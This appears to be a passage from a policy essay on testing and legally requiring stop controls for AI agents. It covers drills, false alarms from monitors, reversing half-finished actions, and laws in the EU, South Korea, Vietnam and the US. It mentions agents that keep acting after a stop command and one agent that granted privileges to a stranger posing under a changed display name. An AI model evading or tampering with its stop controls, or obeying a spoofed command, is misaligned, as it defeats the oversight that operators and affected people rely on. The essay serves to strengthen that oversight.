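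The company should time each drill until the last change in the log. In the first drill that took 20 minutes, although the control panel showed success after ten seconds. The company should also set a limit on the number of changes, because the agents may become faster and make more changes in the same time. In its *Responsible AI Standard*, one of the company policies that Perez surveyed, Microsoft asks developers to state how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere. A drill would show whether the stated time is still correct.

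Agents that run the same software tend to fail together, so stopping 200 identical agents in a drill may provide little more evidence than stopping one. If their failures were independent, 200 successes would suggest that fewer than about 1.5% of agents would fail to stop in future. The drill would be more useful if it included some agents that are restarting, some that are waiting for a timer and some that cannot reach the login service. It also leaves out the time people need to notice trouble, since it begins with an order to stop. A harder version would introduce a harmless fault and measure how long the staff take to find it.

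### The costs of an easy stop

Making a stop easy to use also makes it easy to misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious uses of emergency alarms in 2018, according to Perez.

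Monitors that stop agents automatically also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly halts an agent once in every thousand hours of work, a company with 200 agents running day and night will have about five needless stops a day. Its staff will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, as Citigroup's did when markets became volatile, and may forget to restore the original setting.

A false alarm does less harm when the response is mild. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and reserves a permanent kill switch for critical cases. Each step is another control that someone has to test.

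A stop can also leave work half finished. An agent that halts during a transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to another. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. Perez suggests delaying when some actions become final, for instance by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would also give people more time to notice a mistake. But it would slow agents down, so he would limit it to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait.

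Strangers and attackers may also use the control, so it should not be able to delete files or hand over privileges, as one agent did for the stranger who had changed his display name. If the control can only pause the agent, a false command wastes some time but destroys nothing by itself. An operator can then let many people pause an agent and require stronger proof of identity for anything permanent. Perez would check a command's sender outside the agent, so that the agent cannot decide whether a valid command applies to it.

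Even a pause can be dangerous if people depend on what the agent is running. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to keep a minimum service going when they lose their AI systems. That would make it easier to decide to stop an agent, because patients or customers would not lose all service at once.

### Laws that require a stop to exist

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements for some kind of stop. Only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use, for example by suspending the service or revoking a licence.

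The best-known requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Many email and coding agents will not count as high-risk. The provider must design a high-risk system so that a human overseer can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The EU has postponed the application date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products that EU safety laws already cover.

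The clause requires a stop to exist when the provider supplies the system. Perez notes that the supporting rules on documentation and instructions apply before deployment, that the Act does not define a safe state, and that no public authority may use the button. The Act partly addresses later changes by requiring deployers to monitor the system and by giving the provider's duties to any company that substantially modifies it. But drift is mostly changes too small to count as substantial, and neither rule specifically requires testing the stop.

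South Korea's law has a different gap. The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the government may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it has no way to carry out. Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Suspending a system depends on being able to stop it, but Perez reports no requirement to test this beforehand.

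### What it would mean to require a working stop

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closer to requiring that stop controls keep working. The bill would make large AI companies "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, and would then have to verify that it had complied.

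A company whose switch had decayed would no longer be maintaining the capability. But the bill does not require drills, and it provides for an audit only after a company reports carrying out an emergency order. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This protects companies from penalties for honest mistakes, but it also weakens their incentive to look for defects. A company that never tested its switch might discover a fault during an emergency and, under the bill's wording, could still have 30 days to fix it.

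The detailed rules might require tests, and penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions would give companies some reason to check that the switch works. Even a working switch might not stop a whole agent, because an agent program on a customer's computer could continue with commands it had received before the company stopped the model.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Two weeks later, Lieu called for Congress to pass it by the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law by October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early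 January 2027.

Perez proposes a broader duty for everyone who controls a point where an agentic system can be interrupted. They would have to stay able to stop the system there and do so when an authority orders it. Before deployment, they would also need a joint plan that binds everyone whose cooperation the stop requires. Otherwise each company might have a working switch, but nobody could coordinate their use. The companies and internet registries that fought the Conficker worm after 2008 had to rely on goodwill, and one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything.

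In this proposal, Perez also calls for a continuing capacity to stop agents, but he says more about who must have it than about how to check that it works. He would have institutions test whether they can restore essential records from offline copies. He does not describe a similar drill for stopping agents, although one would fit easily into the joint plan.

The interruptibility principle in the Singapore Consensus sets the most demanding goal. People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions "at any point", and the agent should not be able to tamper with the controls. Taken literally, this requires a stop that always works and a way to undo what the agent has done. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs is responsible for providing the way to undo its actions. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, but it is not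 binding, and the principle does not mention drills. Bengio and colleagues also leave for future work how to retire an agent safely, including how to revoke its credentials and end its subagents and background tasks.

Industrial safety standards are more specific. IEC 61511, for example, requires periodic proof tests of the whole shutdown system. A comparable rule for AI agents could require operators to record the date of their last full drill, the number of agents involved and the time from the stop command to the last agent action. It could also require a new drill after any change to how agents start, restart or log in.

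Such a rule could turn into paperwork, as Knight Capital's review of its controls did. Measured times are harder to invent than a statement that a control exists, but a company could still choose easy conditions for its drills. An outside inspector could choose the date and the fault, but companies would have to give that inspector access to systems they prefer to keep private. A person with one agent on a home computer can test it more simply by giving it a harmless task, sending the stop command, restarting the program and checking whether any files or messages change afterwards.
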